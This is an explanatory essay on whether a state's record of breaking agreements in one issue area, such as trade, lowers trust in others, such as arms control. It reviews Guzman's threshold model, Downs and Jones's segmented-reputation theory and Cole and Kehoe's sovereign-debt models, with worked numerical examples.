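# Does a state's record in one issue area affect how far it is trusted in another?

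## What is a state's reputation for keeping agreements?

A state's reputation for compliance is what other states believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it keeps its agreements. Governments use these beliefs to decide whether to sign an agreement and how much to concede in return for the other side's promises. Often their only evidence comes from a different issue area. For example, a government that has seen a rival break a trade deal may soon have to negotiate with that rival over weapons or artificial intelligence (AI), and must then decide whether to trust it less because of the broken deal.

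An issue area is a field of cooperation with its own agreements and officials, such as trade, debt, the environment or arms control. A spillover is a change in trust in one issue area caused by conduct in another. The size of a spillover is hard to judge even in a well-known case. In 2002 the administration of US President George W. Bush raised tariffs on steel in violation of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The legal scholar Rachel Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, describes a broad and a narrow reading of what other governments could infer from this. In the broad reading, the tariffs suggested a disregard for international agreements in general, which could make it harder for many later administrations to reach agreements on trade, security and human rights. In the narrow reading, the tariffs were evidence only about US compliance with trade rules in politically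 sensitive sectors such as steel, textiles and agriculture. Brewster objects that the leading theory of reputation could accommodate both readings.

### Promises without a court

A domestic court can enforce a contract, but no third party can effectively enforce an agreement between countries, as the economist Scott Barrett observes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (1999). The International Court of Justice can put pressure on a state but cannot force it to comply. A state can also withdraw from a treaty if it gives sufficient notice. Governments therefore have to judge in advance whether a partner will keep its word.

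In *After Hegemony* (1984), the political scientist Robert Keohane compared governments considering an agreement to people buying a used car. The seller knows whether the car is sound but the buyer does not, so a wary buyer may turn down a good one. Governments likewise reject or undervalue agreements that would have benefited both sides, because they cannot be sure of their partner's commitment. A good record reduces this doubt, so it is an asset even to a government that cares nothing for honour.

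Keohane thought the other incentives to comply were weaker than reputation. Retaliation also hurts the government that carries it out, and when a breach harms many countries slightly, none of them has much reason to punish it severely. When he wrote, members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, had used its provisions for retaliation only once, and without effect. Fear of setting a bad precedent also deters little, because the rule-breaker bears only a share of the damage, whereas a bad reputation harms the rule-breaker alone. Reputation matters only if governments expect further dealings with one another, watch each other's conduct, and place less value on agreements with partners whose record is poor.

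### Punishment, resolve and moral standing

A breach can have consequences that involve no loss of trust. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, distinguishes three things a state considering a breach might fear: non-cooperation in kind, punishment, and difficulty finding partners later. The first is reciprocity, in which the injured party withholds its own performance under the same agreement. If one country restores a tariff it had promised to cut, its partner restores one too. The second is retaliation, in which the injured party harms the other state as punishment. Retaliation in a different issue area is a linkage penalty, and a government may impose one on a state that it considers perfectly reliable in that area.

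In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) use "reputation" only for the harm that follows when states revise their estimate of a violator's reliability. This harm falls mostly in the future and on other agreements, and it can come from states that the breach did not affect. The distinction matters for policy because a researcher who thinks states keep an agreement to protect their reputations will recommend more transparency, so that more governments learn of any breach. Downs and Jones point out that this policy will not work if the states in fact comply because they fear the injured party's direct response.

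A reputation for keeping agreements also differs from a reputation for resolve, which is a belief about how far a state will risk war to get what it wants. Much of the older literature on credibility in security affairs concerns resolve. Seeking a reputation for resolve can work against a reputation for compliance because, as Thompson notes, a government may violate an agreement to look tough.

Moral standing differs from both. Brewster observes that a state breaks no promise by declining to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases or the International Criminal Court, although many people will think it a poor global citizen. States can also break the law for reasons that others consider good, as when an independent commission described NATO's bombing of Serbia as illegal but legitimate.

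### Guzman's threshold model

In *Reputation and International Law* (2006), the legal scholar Andrew Guzman offers a simple model of how a reputation for compliance rises and falls. The model considers how much more a state would gain by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, leaving aside any effect on its reputation. Observers expect a state with a good reputation to comply as long as this extra gain is no greater than some amount X. They expect a state with a bad reputation to comply only up to a smaller amount, Y.

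After the state acts, observers compare its conduct with what they expected. If it acted as expected, they have no reason to change their belief about it, though they may hold that belief with more confidence. An unexpected breach lowers the state's reputation, and unexpected compliance raises it.

Suppose that X is $100 million and Y is $40 million. A trade agreement obliges a state to keep its market open to foreign steel, and the government would be $70 million better off if it closed the market. If the state has a good reputation, observers expect it to comply, since 70 is less than 100. If it closes the market anyway, they learn that it will not bear a cost of $70 million and begin to treat its limit as $40 million. Before the breach, a potential partner would have expected the state to keep an agreement that cost it $60 million. Now the partner expects a breach, so it will offer less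 or decline to make the agreement.

A state with a bad reputation could close its market in the same circumstances and lose nothing, because nobody expected better. By keeping the market open it would improve its name. The same reasoning gives different results at other costs:

| Cost of complying | Expected of a state with a good reputation | Expected of a state with a bad reputation | Conduct that changes beliefs |
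|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | Compliance | Compliance | A breach by either |
| $20 million | Compliance | Compliance | A breach by either |
| $70 million | Compliance | Breach | A breach by the state with the good reputation; compliance by the other |
| $150 million | Breach | Breach | Compliance by either |

A state cannot build a reputation for keeping agreements by keeping promises it has no reason to break. Guzman gives the example of a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho promise not to invade each other. Both would comply without the treaty, so observers learn nothing from their compliance about how either would act when tempted to break an agreement. Some breaches are equally uninformative. When civil war makes parts of a country too dangerous for environmental officials to enter, everyone expects the government to fall short of its environmental treaties, so its reputation does not suffer.

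A count of promises kept is therefore a poor measure of reliability. Barrett calls the overall record of compliance with international agreements exemplary, but adds that countries may be signing only what they would have done anyway, or accepting obligations too weak to tempt anyone to break them. In Guzman's terms, a record of that kind consists largely of Iceland–Lesotho treaties. Counting is also difficult because, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance*, it is unclear how to weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

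The thresholds may reflect a state's incentives rather than anything like national character. In Guzman's account, a state forgoes the gains from a breach because a good reputation lets it make better agreements later, so a state that expects many future negotiations will give up more than one that expects few. Brewster objects that governments make these decisions, and a government whose term ends in two years has little reason to consider losses the country will suffer in ten. If so, how much a state will give up to keep an agreement can change with its electoral calendar even when its long-run interests stay the same.

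The model also involves two levels of belief. First-order beliefs are what observers think of a state, and second-order beliefs are what people in that state think the observers think. Reputation consists of first-order beliefs, but it can restrain a government only through second-order ones. Leaders who wrongly believe that breaking an agreement won't hurt their reputation have no reputational reason to keep it, while leaders who overestimate the damage may keep agreements they could have broken with little harm.

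Guzman assumes that observers know what compliance would have cost, and acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. In practice they often have to guess. A state that closes its steel market may have a low threshold, or it may have suffered a compliance cost shock, an unforeseen change such as a recession or a rebellion that makes an agreement more costly to keep. An observer who cannot tell whether the temptation was $70 million or $150 million does not know whether to be surprised by the breach, and will learn less from it.

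### One reputation or several

Guzman's model leaves open whether a threshold that observers infer from a state's conduct over steel also applies to its promises about missiles. The traditional view is that it does, because a state has a single, general reputation that a breach in any issue area damages. The prospect of that damage gives the state a reason to keep even agreements that it would otherwise break. According to *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (Brewster 2009), one of the few points on which scholars of international law agree is that reputation can sustain fairly high compliance.

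The best-known statements of the view are brief, and none limits the damage to a state's reputation to the field in which the breach occurred. Keohane wrote that tarnishing a government's good reputation "imposes costs by making agreements more difficult to reach". Barrett wrote that a reputation damaged by noncompliance "can make it difficult for a deviant to enter into future agreements". Abram and Antonia Chayes wrote in *The New Sovereignty* (1995) that a member of an international organisation that goes back on a commitment "compromises in some degree its reputation as a reliable partner".

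It is less clear how firmly these writers believed that a state has a single reputation. Barrett presents the argument as one interpretation of the high rate of compliance and then questions it. In 1993, the Chayeses wrote that contemporary realists, who explain state conduct by power and interest, had come to accept that states care about being known as reliable contractual partners. Keohane argued that breaking the rules in one issue area was likely to affect others, but partly because the injured partners would retaliate, which does not require a general loss of trust. Downs and Jones, who assembled many of these quotations, concede that authors often switch between a single reputation and a separate one for each area, and that classifying them is a matter of interpretation. They also found no detailed justification of the single-reputation theory in the literature.

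They themselves argue that reputation is segmented. In their view, a breach makes observers trust the violator less only in agreements that are exposed to similar shocks to the cost of compliance and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. All but the newest states therefore have several reputations, and a breach in one issue area may not affect trust in another.

Reputations may also attach to leaders or to regimes. *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, by Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, cites research finding that they can attach to leaders. Below, "state" means whoever governs.

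In the steel example, if reputation is general, the state that closed its market at a cost of $70 million drops to the lower threshold in every field, including arms control. If reputations are segmented, it drops only in trade, and perhaps only for agreements like the one it broke.

Brewster argues that if a government that violates a human rights treaty loses trust only on human rights, it will still be invited to join trade and security agreements, so the loss will deter it very little. The problem is worst for treaties that protect public goods such as a stable climate, which benefit every country whether or not it has contributed. Shutting a violator out of climate agreements would harm the climate further, so the complying members are unlikely to do it. Reputation can protect such a treaty only if breaking it harms the violator in another issue area.

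Guzman also sees an offsetting benefit in separate reputations. If only conduct in trade affects a state's reputation in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would affect a general one. If the United States wanted new trade agreements but cared little about environmental ones, it would then have a strong reason to keep its trade promises and a weak reason to keep its environmental promises. Guzman considers complete separation implausible, but leaves open how much a state's reputation in one area affects its reputation in another.

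## Why might a breach in one area say little about another?

If every breach harmed a state in all its other agreements, breaking even a minor treaty would be enormously damaging, and breaches would be rare. Downs and Jones doubt that the damage is so great, because states break agreements considerably more often than one would then expect. The same state is also often reliable under some agreements and unreliable under others. Downs and Jones find it hard to believe that other governments, which can see this, would ignore it.

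They compare the situation to hiring a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer to build a website, only to find that he can't do the basics. If he has just moved into the neighbourhood, you may decide that he is untrustworthy in general and drop a plan to pay him to look after your house, car and pets while you are away for two months. If you have known him since childhood and he has always done his jobs faithfully, you will more likely conclude that he overrates his programming. You would hesitate to let him tutor your daughter in programming, but you would still let him look after the house.

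The comparison is consistent with both theories of reputation. The stranger's failure counts against him everywhere because you have nothing else to judge him by, while the familiar teenager's years of good work outweigh one bad website. On this account, a state's reputation in one area depends less on its record in others as direct evidence builds up in each.

### Uneven records

States comply with their agreements at different rates in different issue areas, which counts against one defence of the single-reputation theory. Nobody had defended the theory in detail, so Downs and Jones constructed two defences of it. One is that reliability reflects a basic trait of a state, such as its leaders' ideology or its geopolitical position, so a breach anywhere is evidence about that trait. But if the trait were fixed, the state should comply at much the same rate everywhere, just as we expect an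 honest person to be honest in all her dealings.

The other defence is that states keep their word strategically, because a good reputation benefits them. This defence can accommodate uneven records, since a state might have strategic reasons to be more reliable in trade than in fisheries. But other governments would notice the difference and rely on the trade record when they negotiated about trade. The state would then have several reputations, and its average rate of compliance would be of little use to anyone.

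An uneven record across treaties does not rule out a single underlying willingness to keep promises. In Guzman's threshold model, a state that will sacrifice the same amount to keep any promise still breaks some treaties more often than others, because some are more tempting to break. Guzman points out that ignoring an agreed border risks war, whereas ignoring a human rights treaty may leave a state better off, and that nobody would expect equal compliance with the two. A government therefore cannot predict a partner's conduct from that willingness alone, and must also ask what makes each agreement hard to keep.

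### Why states break agreements they value

The formal models best known to international lawyers predict perfect compliance, so they cannot explain occasional breaches. Downs and Jones turned instead to models in which the gain from cheating changes over time. In one by the economist Joel Sobel, a player whose partner cannot fully observe these changes builds a good reputation while cheating offers little gain, then exploits it when the gain is large. In Downs and Jones's own account, which does not require this exploitation, a state benefits from an agreement but the burden of complying fluctuates, and the state breaks the agreement when a shock pushes that burden above the benefit.

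The shocks that lead a state to break a treaty differ from one agreement to another. Abram and Antonia Chayes traced most treaty violations to ambiguous wording, limits on what a state can do, and unexpected social, economic or political change. Downs and Jones add that none of these need affect all of a state's treaties equally. The United States, with its size and border traffic, has a far harder time policing the convention on trade in endangered species than Switzerland does, while many other agreements require about the same capacity from every member. A mild recession may affect a government's respect for human rights quite differently from its debt payments or its compliance with a pesticide agreement. Even compliance with two environmental treaties can depend on different shocks, so a state may have several reputations within one issue area.

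In theory, treaty members could prevent most of these breaches with harsher penalties, such as agreeing to abandon the treaty forever after a single violation. Downs and Jones know of few if any cases in which states have done so. One of their two explanations is that nobody would believe the threat. For example, a group of oil producers might agree to limit output, and one might then overproduce to pay for putting down a rebellion. If the others respond by pumping freely, the violator eventually loses more than it gained, but every producer is worse off and all would do better to restore the limits. Since they can foresee this, they have no reason to expect the punishment to last.

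Downs and Jones prefer the other explanation, that states want to be able to break agreements occasionally. On this view, many GATT members accepted weak enforcement because they knew high unemployment would one day make temporary tariffs hard to resist.

They then extend this reasoning to reputation, arguing that distrusting a state in all fields because of one breach would be as wasteful as an excessive punishment, so rational states will not do it. This step is doubtful because a government can choose a milder punishment to avoid waste, but it cannot choose to believe that a partner is reliable for the same reason. If breaches in trade did predict breaches in arms control, a careful government would have to take them into account. The case for segmented reputations therefore depends on whether the same causes produce breaches in both fields.

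### Shared shocks and the value of an agreement

Downs and Jones use this account of breaches to argue that a breach reduces trust only in agreements that are exposed to the same shocks and that the state values no more than the one it broke. The second condition assumes that a state will bear a larger shock to keep a more valuable agreement. The United States values the WTO more than a fishing treaty with a small state, so a rise in costs that led it to break the fishing treaty might not affect its trade commitments. Downs and Jones apply this to an incident in Haiti, where a small number of local security forces turned back US troops trying to land at Port-au-Prince on a United Nations mission. A US policy maker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones reply that nobody needed to reassure Germany that the United States would still defend it, because it would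 not have occurred to German officials that Washington valued the two commitments equally. The incident is an imperfect illustration, since it tested American resolve more than compliance with a treaty.

Suppose treaty A is worth 10 to a state and treaty B is worth 3. A single shock puts the same burden on the state for each treaty it keeps. That burden is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12, and the state breaks a treaty when the burden exceeds the treaty's worth. It therefore breaks A if the burden is above 10, which has a probability of 2/12, or 1/6. It breaks B if the burden is above 3, which has a probability of 9/12, or 3/4. Every shock that breaks A also breaks B, but shocks between 3 and 10 break only B.

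If a partner in treaty B hears that the state has broken treaty A, it can be certain that the state will break B too. A partner in A learns less from hearing only that the state has broken B. It knows that the shock was between 3 and 12, and the state breaks A only if the shock is above 10, so the probability that the state breaks A rises from 1/6 to 2/9, or from about 17% to 22%. Under the value condition, it should not rise at all. The condition holds exactly only if the partner can also see that the state has kept A. The shock must then have been between 3 and 10, and the breach of B gives the partner no reason to worry about A.

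| What observers learn | Probability that the state breaks A | Probability that the state breaks B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| It broke A | – | 1 |
| It broke B | 2/9 | – |
| It kept A | – | 7/10 |
| It kept B | 0 | – |

Suppose treaty A is worth 10 to a state and treaty B is worth only 3. If the state keeps B, it cannot have suffered a shock large enough to make it break A. If it breaks B, the shock may still have been too small to make it break A, so observers learn less about A from the breach.

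If independent shocks affect the two treaties, all these differences disappear. The probability of a breach stays at 1/6 for A and 3/4 for B, whatever happens to the other treaty. In this example, the shared-shock condition is exact and the value condition is only approximate.

The figures describe a single year. If each year brought a fresh shock, and everyone knew the range of shocks and the worth of each treaty, observers would learn nothing from this year's breach about next year's conduct. A breach can damage a reputation only if observers are unsure about something that lasts, such as how severe the state's shocks tend to be. Suppose they think the shocks are equally likely to range from 0 to 12 or from 0 to 6, and that the state would never break A if the range were 0 to 6. They then put the chance that it breaks A next year at about 8%. If it breaks B this year, severe shocks look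 more likely and the chance rises to 10%, or to 9% if they see that it kept A. If it breaks A, they know that the shocks are severe, and the chance doubles to 17%. The minor breach therefore damages trust in the major treaty, but much less than a breach of the major treaty does.

The order in which the state breaks the treaties also depends on the shock imposing the same burden under both. If the burden were four times as heavy under A, the state would break A first. Downs and Jones acknowledge that a commitment's burden matters as well as its benefit, but their two conditions do not fully allow for this.

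Goldfien, Joseph and McManus apply a similar idea in a neighbouring field. They argue that observers can learn how a leader will behave in an international crisis from the leader's choices at home, to the extent that what the leader stands to lose is similar in both.

### Strong, weak and new states

Under the value condition, reputation protects strong states most, although they need it least. Strong states tend to be the partners that others value most. Downs and Jones compare them to a firm's most important client. If the firm breaks its contract with that client, all its other clients have reason to worry, but few of them are alarmed if it breaks a contract with a minor client. Weak states have the most to learn from how a partner treats others, because the partner probably values them no more than the state it has just let down.

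This holds for agreements whose benefits a state can withhold from one partner, such as trade agreements and alliances. A breach of a treaty that protects a public good affects every member. The reputational damage then depends on how much the violator values the treaty as a whole.

Other states lose little reputation by breaking promises to poor states, yet in Downs and Jones's view poor states suffer heavily for their own violations. In a later chapter, *Reputation, compliance and development* (2004), they add that developing states generally have poorer compliance records than developed ones. These records may worsen before they improve, because multilateral agreements are likely to multiply faster than the states' economies grow. The shared-shock condition suggests that such states may also have less segmented reputations than rich ones, because a government short of money and trained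 officials will have trouble with many treaties at once.

New states, and new regimes that break sharply with the past, don't yet have separate records in different issue areas, so a breach in one area may count against them in others. Downs and Jones expect potential partners to test them on agreements of modest importance before risking anything valuable. A newcomer that hopes for better agreements later has a strong reason to pass these tests, so it should comply more than the average state.

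Downs and Jones expect this to have little effect on compliance worldwide, since few states are new at any time and each soon acquires a record. Separate reputations should form quickly in trade and human rights, where governments often have to choose whether to comply, and more slowly in defensive alliances, which states seldom have to honour. They suggest that this may be one reason why security specialists argue so much about reputation. They do not discuss established states entering a field where they have never made an agreement, but the same reasoning should apply, since partners with no direct record to consult have more reason to look at the state's conduct elsewhere.

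### Trade and security as central areas

Downs and Jones expect some issue areas to be more self-contained than others. They think trade is probably "central", because recessions and many other shocks that affect trade agreements also affect compliance in other areas. They say much the same of security, because a major shock there is likely to affect both trade and human rights agreements. They think breaches of environmental and human rights treaties have narrower implications. Other things being equal, they expect reputation to support compliance most in trade and security, and least in environmental regulation and human rights.

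Under their theory, then, a trade violation could still be a reason to doubt a state's arms control promises if, for instance, a recession made both a tariff promise and an expensive disarmament programme harder to keep. But the violator would also have to value the arms agreement no more than the trade agreement it broke, which is unlikely if the arms agreement limits a rival's most dangerous weapons. The inference is stronger in the other direction. A state that breaks a highly valued security agreement in a military emergency may well neglect its trade promises too.

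Downs and Jones admit that little is known about which shocks affect which agreements, and they offer little systematic evidence that reputations are separate. They report that the literature contains virtually no examples of a breach in one area jeopardising a state's reputation in every other area. The lack of examples fits their theory, but it could also mean that few scholars had looked for such cases. A breach could also damage a state's reputation in some other areas but not all, as their own remarks about trade and security imply.

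The theory also assumes that governments are well informed. A government has to track a partner's reliability under each agreement, and estimate how much the partner values each one and what makes it hard to keep. Downs and Jones concede that governments may not be able to draw such fine distinctions, and add that compliance data are often extremely poor and based on what states report about themselves. A government without good data might instead judge the state as a whole, and its distrust would then extend to more agreements than the theory predicts.

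### Does segmentation make reputation weak?

In *The Limits of International Law* (2005), the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner accepted that states care about their reputations, and they used this, along with reciprocity and retaliation, to explain cooperation between pairs of states. But they drew on Downs and Jones's theory to doubt that reputation could support multilateral treaties, partly because a state might have a good record on trade treaties and a bad one on environmental treaties.

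Guzman replied that this was no reason to dismiss reputation. A state with a good name in trade and a poor one in environmental matters will find trade treaties easier to make, because its promises on trade are more credible, and it will want to keep those promises to protect that advantage. Goldsmith and Posner had also objected that states have many concerns besides a reputation for compliance. Guzman answered that reputation, like every other influence on a state, operates at the margin. It will tip some decisions towards compliance, and stronger interests will outweigh it in others.

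Guzman is right that a segmented reputation can still affect conduct. But this does little to answer Goldsmith and Posner's strongest doubts, which were about treaties meant to solve problems requiring collective action by many countries, notably environmental protection. In Guzman's own illustration, the United States has a weaker reputational reason to comply with environmental commitments than with those in the other issue area. Guzman also left open where the boundaries between reputations lie. They might separate issue areas, successive governments or pairs of countries, and each possibility would give a violator different partners to worry about.

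Downs and Jones hold that reputation usually has only modest power to enforce compliance, but they reject the conclusion that it is irrelevant. Goldsmith and Posner remained sceptical in *The Limits of International Law Fifteen Years Later* (2021). They note that some critics had called their notion of reputation impoverished, and they defend their models as deliberately simple. They also restate their view that cooperation between two states is more robust than cooperation among many.

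*Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation* makes another objection, that pessimism about reputation defines it too narrowly by equating it with the credibility of a state's commitments. Downs and Jones had allowed for this point in a footnote, which says that a breach with a narrow effect on perceived reliability might harm a state's social standing as much as any other breach, or more. Lost standing may well deter a government, but it gives a potential partner no reason to expect the state to break a different agreement.

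### What observers can infer from a breach

Participants in the dispute over segmentation assume that observers can predict a state's later conduct from a breach, at least within one field. Brewster questions this because governments change, and observers can easily see when they do. Many commentators said that the Bush administration had damaged the United States' reputation by violating the Geneva Conventions in its treatment of detainees at Guantanamo Bay. A successor with different views could repair the damage fairly easily if observers blamed that administration's idea of acceptable policy, but if they blamed what American voters were willing to support, repair would take longer and require voters to keep electing more moderate leaders.

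Observers might instead have blamed the American system for giving presidents wide discretion, especially in wartime. Only a constitutional change or a long record of restraint would then restore trust. Brewster notes that in this case reputation would have little influence on a president, because a president could do little to change it. Where observers placed the blame would also affect how far distrust spread, since wartime discretion should worry a military ally more than a partner in a fisheries agreement.

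A breach in one area may even raise trust in another. Brewster imagines a Green Party coming to power. Its government may be more likely than the previous one to keep environmental treaties, but less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental regulation. If it breaks the trade agreement, observers could reasonably expect it to comply better with the environmental treaties. Brewster uses this example against Guzman's later argument that the damage from a breach spreads across issue areas, weakening with distance.

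In the two-treaty example, the Green Party case would mean that whatever makes B harder to keep makes A easier to keep. If the shock to A always equalled 12 minus the shock to B, a breach of B would lower the probability of a breach of A from 1/6 to zero. Downs and Jones ask whether two agreements face similar shocks, but a shock can also affect two agreements in opposite ways.

Brewster's complaint that the leading theory could fit either reading of the steel tariffs applies more widely, because scholars use reputation as an "error term" that can account for any outcome. Downs and Jones's conditions partly answer this complaint by identifying in advance which partners should trust the violator less after a breach. But they do so only if researchers can establish why the breach happened, and how much the violator valued each agreement, without looking at how the partners reacted. Otherwise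 researchers could explain any reaction after the fact by adjusting their estimates of the shock or the values.

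## When would a breach in one area lower trust everywhere?

The fullest theory of general reputation comes from economists who wanted to know why governments repay foreign debt. Lenders can rarely seize enough of a defaulting government's property to cover their losses. The usual explanation was that a defaulter would lose its good reputation with lenders and could not borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1988) argued in *Sovereign Debt* that fear of this loss is never enough by itself to make a small country repay. If they are right, lenders must be relying either on direct penalties or on a reputation that extends beyond the debt market.

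### Default and saving abroad

Bulow and Rogoff assume that a government in default can still hold assets abroad. It can keep money in foreign banks, buy shares, or pay in advance for a contract that compensates it when its export prices fall. Foreign firms have no reason to refuse, since the government pays first and they do not need to trust it.

Suppose a government repays its debt only because it fears a bad reputation. At some date the present value of its debt reaches a peak, and from then on the government pays lenders more than it borrows from them. If it defaults at the peak and puts those payments into foreign assets instead, it can protect itself against bad years at least as well as before and have money left over. Lenders who foresee this will not let the debt grow that large. The same argument applies to any smaller peak, so they will not lend at all.

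In the Minneapolis Fed's *Quarterly Review* (1997), the economists Harold Cole and Patrick Kehoe describe a government that needs money every second year for a project that pays off a year later. Suppose the project costs $1 billion and returns $2 billion, and the interest rate is 11%. If the government always repays, it pays back $1.11 billion each time and keeps $0.89 billion. If it defaults once, it keeps the whole $2 billion. It can then spend $1.1 billion and deposit $0.9 billion abroad, which grows to $1 billion by the time the project next needs money. It can repeat this indefinitely, so it ends up richer and never needs to borrow again.

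Lending becomes possible if creditors can hurt a defaulter directly, for instance by obstructing its trade. Bulow and Rogoff prove that the debt then cannot exceed the present value of the losses creditors can impose, and that a record of repayment does not raise this limit. They accept that a default might damage a country's wider image, perhaps by setting off a trade war, and that this could support some lending. The cost of the trade war would then limit how much could be lent.

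Cole and Kehoe (1997), in *Models of Sovereign Debt*, reply that this story involves no real notion of reputation and gives no particular reason why a default should lead to a trade war. Such a trade war would be a linkage penalty. In their own theory, the defaulter's partners in other fields withdraw because they no longer trust it, not because they want to punish it.

### Honest governments and their imitators

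Cole and Kehoe suppose that there are two types of government. An honest government so dislikes breaking contracts that it never breaks one, whether with lenders or anyone else. A normal government breaks a contract whenever it gains by doing so. Partners cannot see which type they are dealing with, so they start with some probability *p* that the government is honest and revise it after seeing what the government does.

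They revise it by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. If a normal government would keep a contract with probability σ, then partners who see the government keep it will believe that it is honest with probability

*p*′ = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)σ).

Suppose observers think there is a 10% chance that a government is honest, meaning it would never break a contract, and that a normal government would keep this particular contract half the time. If they see the contract kept, they raise their estimate to 18%. If they think a normal government would certainly keep it, their estimate stays at 10%, because both kinds of government would have done the same thing. A breach of any contract lowers the estimate to zero, because an honest government would not have broken one.

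Once a government reveals that it is normal, partners refuse all dealings with it, even though they knew from the start that it was probably normal. Cole and Kehoe explain this by reasoning backwards from a final year. In that year a normal government has no future dealings to protect, so it will break any contract it has, and nobody who knows its type will sign one. It therefore has nothing to lose by breaking its contracts the year before, and so on back to the present. So a government that reveals its type by defaulting on a bank loses its workers and investors too. Since it loses everyone's trust by breaking one contract, a normal government will either keep all its contracts or break them all together.

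### Why a second loan adds nothing

Even when distrust spreads in this way, it does not always give a government a reason to repay. Suppose the government also borrows from bankers in a second country on identical terms, and a default on either group makes both stop lending. The government can default on both at once, which doubles its gain as well as its loss, so if it would have defaulted on one loan, it will still default on two.

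A borrower eventually stops needing its lenders. Cole and Kehoe (1994), in *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships With Enduring and Transient Benefits*, call the benefits of such a relationship transient, and show that the same problem arises outside debt. In one example, two countries draw oil from a shared field. They recover more if both pump slowly, but when only the last barrels remain, each does better by pumping fast. Both can foresee this, so neither has a reason to hold back the year before, or in any earlier year, and they never cooperate. A threat to end cooperation over the oil therefore cannot make a government repay its bankers, because it would pump fast anyway. Cole and Kehoe suggest that a project to build a single space station would have the same weakness.

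Some relationships stay valuable to a government however much it has already gained from them. For example, foreign companies may drill for oil each year, or citizens may open shops, if they trust the government not to tax away the proceeds. Cole and Kehoe say that such relationships have enduring benefits, and find that the risk of losing one can be enough to deter a normal government from defaulting.

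### How much a steady relationship can secure

In their main example, the government borrows as before but also depends on a number of private projects, each of which yields output every year. It has promised the people who run them a share, but could keep everything. Cole and Kehoe derive a simple condition under which it will repay its lenders to avoid losing the projects:

ρ < (β*A* − ω)*N*.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in this example |
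|---|---|---|
| β | What the government considers $1 next year to be worth today | 0.9 |
| ρ | Repayment due on a loan of one unit, equal to 1/β | 1.11 |
| *A* | Yearly output of each project | 2 |
| ω | The least that the people running a project will accept for a year's effort | 1 |
| *N* | Number of projects | 2 |

The left side is what the government saves by defaulting on its loan. With amounts in billions of dollars, this is 1.11. The right side is what it gains by keeping its promises to the projects for one more year before seizing their output. If it seizes the output now, it gets 4. If it waits, it gets 2 this year after paying everyone, and can take 4 next year, which is worth 3.6 today. Waiting brings in 5.6 altogether, or 1.6 more than seizing the output now. Since 1.11 is less than 1.6, the government repays the loan. (Cole and Kehoe assume at one point that ω is below 1, which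 would only widen the gap.)

If there were only one project, the right side would be 0.8 and the condition would fail. But the condition compares seizing the output now with waiting just one year. A government that can expect two more years of good relations gains 0.8 plus 0.9 times 0.8, or 1.52, which is more than 1.11. A smaller relationship can therefore secure the same debt if it is expected to last longer.

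People may work with a government even if they think it is probably not honest. In the final year, they will work on a project only if they think there is at least a 50% chance that the government will pay them, because the most it can promise them is 2 and their effort is worth 1. In earlier years they need much less confidence that it is honest, since a normal government also has a reason to pay. In this example, the necessary probability of honesty halves with each extra year remaining. If people think there is a 1% chance that the government is honest, a normal government will keep its promises until about seven years before the end, so over fifty years it would keep them for more than forty.

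The theory still depends on that small doubt about the government's type. In their *Quarterly Review* article, Cole and Kehoe also consider governments that everyone knows to be normal and that face no final year. If partners in every field would shun a defaulter, such a government would repay. But partners might just as well shun it only in the field where it defaulted, and then nobody would lend. When the government's type is known, the spread of distrust is a convention that partners may or may not adopt. It is a reasonable inference only if they think some governments hate breaking contracts of every kind.

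### Allies, fish and Peruvian oil

Cole and Kehoe extend their result to a mutual defence pact between two countries. Each year either country may find itself at war, with equal probability, and its ally must decide whether to help. An honest government always helps, while a normal one helps only if it values the protection it can expect in future more than what it would lose by helping now. The danger of war recurs every year, so the pact keeps its value, and over a long enough period it can be worth more than the money a government would save by defaulting. A government may therefore repay its bankers to avoid alarming its ally.

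In the Minneapolis Fed article, they apply the same idea to ordinary treaties, imagining that a fishing treaty with Canada has become very costly to the United States. Washington might still keep the treaty, because breaking it would damage Canada's trust and might even make Japan doubt its defence pact with the United States. Downs and Jones would expect the breach to give Japan little reason for doubt, since the United States values the defence pact far more than the fishing treaty.

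Cole and Kehoe give Peru as a historical example. When Alan García became president in 1985, he limited payments on the foreign debt to 10% of exports and revoked the contracts of foreign oil companies. Capital flight accelerated, and Cole and Kehoe conclude that García had lost his reputation for respecting property and contracts generally. But revoking the oil contracts had already shown investors how he would treat private property, so they did not have to infer it from the limit on debt payments.

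### Other things a breach might reveal

Cole and Kehoe acknowledge that other kinds of uncertainty about governments would produce no spillover. They explained why in 1994 by supposing that some governments are honest with their workers but not with lenders. Workers who see a default then cannot tell whether the government is normal or of this third type. If they initially thought the third type likely enough, they will keep working. A normal government then has little reason to repay its debt, and lenders, foreseeing this, will not lend.

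The probability needed for "likely enough" may be very small. In the example above, a 1% chance that the government is honest kept people working until about seven years before the end. After a default, a 1% chance that it is honest only with workers would do the same, because a normal government could imitate that type instead. A slight doubt about a government's motives can therefore sustain separate reputations as easily as a general one. Yet in 1997 Cole and Kehoe wrote that reputation would support lending whatever other types exist, as long as one type strongly dislikes breaking both kinds of contract. They call this obvious, but it is hard to reconcile with their argument in the 1994 paper.

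The trait that connects different fields can be patience rather than honesty. *Non-Economic Engagement and International Exchange* (Rose and Spiegel 2006) adapts Cole and Kehoe's idea to governments that differ in patience. An environmental treaty costs money now and brings benefits later, so patient governments join more of them. A patient government also has more reason to repay a loan, because it cares more about being able to borrow in future. Lenders can therefore treat membership of environmental treaties as a sign of creditworthiness, even if they don't care about the environment.

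Rose and Spiegel found that countries in more environmental treaties tend to hold more of each other's financial assets, after allowing for other influences. This fits their theory, but the finding is about joining treaties, not breaking them. They also found that belonging to the same treaties mattered separately, which they attribute to a creditor's ability to retaliate by cooperating less on the environment. Some of the connection may therefore reflect fear of that retaliation rather than a belief about how patient a government is.

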